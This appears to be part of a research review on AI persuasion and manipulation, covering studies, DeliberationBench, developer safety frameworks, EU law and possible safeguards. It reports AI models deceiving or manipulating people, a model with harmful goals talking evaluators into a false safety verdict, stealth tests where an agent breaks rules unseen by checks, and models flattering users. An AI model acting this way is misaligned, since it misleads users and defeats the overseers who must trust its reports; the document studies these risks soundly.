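Companies and outside evaluators test a model before its release, partly by reading what it writes about its own behaviour. A model with harmful goals could try to convince them that it is safe, and they would see its arguments because they have to read its output. The damage could be large, since a wrong verdict affects everyone who later uses the model.

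Hackenburg and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Training on human approval made small models' wrong answers more convincing to evaluators, which is some indirect evidence of capability. There is also some evidence that models will comply when instructed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 rarely argued for violence, but they refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

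There is less evidence that models would manipulate people unprompted. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. But it passed only one of four tests of stealth. In one of these tests, a customer-support agent can work faster by breaking rules, as long as occasional automated checks don't catch it. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that the model was very unlikely to cause severe harm through deception, but a more capable model might do better on the same tests.

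Professional assessors should also be harder to sway than people recruited online. They know that the model may be misleading them, and they can read its logs, run further tests and consult colleagues. Nobody has measured how much these advantages help against a model that is more persuasive than champion debaters.

### The case that persuasion by evidence is good news

In *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025), the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford argued that the large British study and the election experiments were good news for human rationality, because facts and evidence worked better than psychological techniques and personal tailoring. In his view, models have no special power over the mind and persuade as people do, by giving reasons.

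Stafford compares the fear of manipulative models with a fear of books. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, but readers learn which books to trust. He expects people to learn which chatbots to trust too, so a model that sacrifices accuracy for persuasion should lose its audience over time. He adds that anyone a model persuades will probably also hear the other side, especially during an election.

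One of Akbulut and colleagues' results supports him. In their conversations about public policy, a model instructed to use manipulative techniques used them in 30.3 per cent of its replies. A model with the same goal but instructed not to deceive used them in 8.8 per cent. The extra manipulation did not significantly increase persuasion.

His claim that the truth will have the advantage looks weaker, since GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them when it was free to invent evidence. People also have to discover a falsehood before they can lose trust in its source. Some quiz takers discovered Claude's falsehoods, but judges in the policy conversations mostly did not discover the ones they were told. A private conversation has no other readers, so a person can't check it against reviews as they could with a book.

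Stafford acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. He likens this to the philosophical definition of bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Before the contest with champion debaters, he also thought that models had not reached superhuman persuasion. The contest still supports his broader point, because the models' lead seemed to come from how much information they could supply.

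Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive models might also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. In the donation experiment, the AI outperformed professional canvassers, whom few small charities could afford. But if every charity used the same model, some of the extra money each raised might come from other good causes.

The effect on public knowledge depends on what the AI replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others made far less accurate ones. They argue that AI should be compared with the political messages people would otherwise have received, many of which are selective or misleading. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others in which talking with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

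### DeliberationBench

If influence can be good or bad, researchers need a way to tell which kind a model has. Judging it by whether people end up with the correct political opinion would require agreement on which opinions are correct. Hewitt and colleagues designed DeliberationBench to avoid needing that agreement. It compares models with a process that people of different views might accept as fair.

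That process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then take the survey again. Changes in their average opinion show roughly how the public's views might change if people had time to study the issues.

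Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, climate policy and the rules for AI chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants in their experiment discussed one of these topics with a model for about ten minutes, while the rest talked with it about travel. The researchers then compared the average change in support for each proposal with the change in the original poll. A model did well if it shifted opinions in the same directions as the poll had.

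The changes were positively associated for both the general political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no significant association, so the discussion itself was probably responsible.

The resemblance was only partial. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the conversations with models, the gap was practically unchanged (0.03 points wider). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than a citizen with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

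The benchmark compares where opinions go, so it can't show how a model moved them. A model that invented statistics in favour of a proposal would score well if the deliberative poll had also raised support for it. A model could also score badly for a good reason, such as telling people about evidence that appeared after the poll. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. They advise against training models to match the benchmark and recommend investigating large differences case by case, particularly those that would benefit the company behind the model.

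The models in this experiment were not told to persuade anyone. The result is some evidence that ordinary conversations with models about policy are fairly benign, but it does not apply when a campaign or a fraudster gives the model a hidden goal.

### Developers' thresholds

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly address what people do with a model after its release, whereas the framework had required OpenAI to test how persuasive a model was before releasing it.

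Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company tests.

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model because it thinks harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

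Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the threshold if it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It may also consider whether similar models from other companies are already available with weaker safeguards. That comparison is sensible for one company, since holding back one model achieves little if others can do the same harm, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

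To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, even in simulated conversations where its only task was to help the user decide. The company concluded that the model was not close to the level that would trigger a closer review, but its report gives no figure for that level.

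Kowal and colleagues dispute the reassuring interpretation. When success was measured by whether people switched sides, the newer model's odds of success were more than double those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment had too few participants to confirm that increase or to rule out a large one. Comparing the two models would also miss the danger if both were already very persuasive.

The larger project by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, shows that the results of such a test depend heavily on its topic. The table compares participants who talked with Gemini 3 Pro to those who read one-sided cards.

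| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their existing view more strongly | More often | More often | Less often, unless the model had instructions to manipulate |
| Switched sides | More often | More often | More often, but only if the model had instructions to manipulate |
| Agreed to a first step, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | More often | No clear difference | No clear difference |
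| Gave up or risked money | No clear difference | More often | No clear difference |

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that success at manipulating people in one area did not predict success in another. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A safety test on British participants may therefore reveal little about the risk elsewhere.

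Google DeepMind currently decides for itself how a change in such small choices translates into severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes parts of the April update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders.

### Legal rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". An AI that talks pensioners out of their savings would meet that condition, but a chatbot that moves a million voters by one point each probably would not, because it would be hard to show significant harm to anyone.

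Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to assess their most capable general-purpose models for harmful manipulation, among other risks. Like the Act, the code defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before release should also look for attempts to manipulate, since no real victims exist yet and researchers can't ethically create them. In their own experiments, however, attempts did not reliably predict effects.

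The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, says that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. This fits the evidence from campaigns and propaganda, where models can persuade people but have had limited access to them.

### What each safeguard would have to change

Training models to be accurate would do more to reduce the harm from persuasion than to make the models less persuasive. If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade about equally well, a truthful model could still win over many voters, but it would leave them with fewer false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy models, because audiences can't enforce it. Accuracy training does little to prevent a model from using true facts selectively, or to prevent someone from running a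 model that hasn't been trained this way.

Monitoring can make would-be manipulators less willing to act and limit their access. An AI company can look for accounts that send thousands of similar messages, a pattern no single recipient could notice, and it can require users to prove who they are. Social media and messaging services can also block automated accounts. But a company cannot monitor a model that a fraudster has downloaded and runs privately, and these measures offer no protection if the company itself slants its chatbot's answers. Outsiders would need to test the chatbot regularly to detect such a slant, perhaps with a benchmark like DeliberationBench.

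Telling people they are talking to an AI has not made models less persuasive. Disclosing whom the AI works for might not either, but it may still be worthwhile because people would know they were hearing an advocate, as in the congestion-charge example.

Limits on deployment could directly reduce chatbots' ability to persuade, for example by making political chatbots write no longer or faster than people do. Such a rule would be easy to state, but AI under these limits still matched the coached debaters, and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once. Applying the rule to all chatbots would also make them slower and less useful to everyone else.

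Another option is to withhold the materials for building more persuasive models. The UK AI Security Institute did not allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts. Many contained personal data, and transcripts that record how much each judge's opinion changed could be used to train a model to persuade.

Assessors need different protection, because they can't avoid the model's output. A company could give the final decision to people who see only test results and logs, not the model's own account of its behaviour. Debate appears to help judges, so the company could also have a second model argue that the first is unsafe, although the two models might share the same faults.
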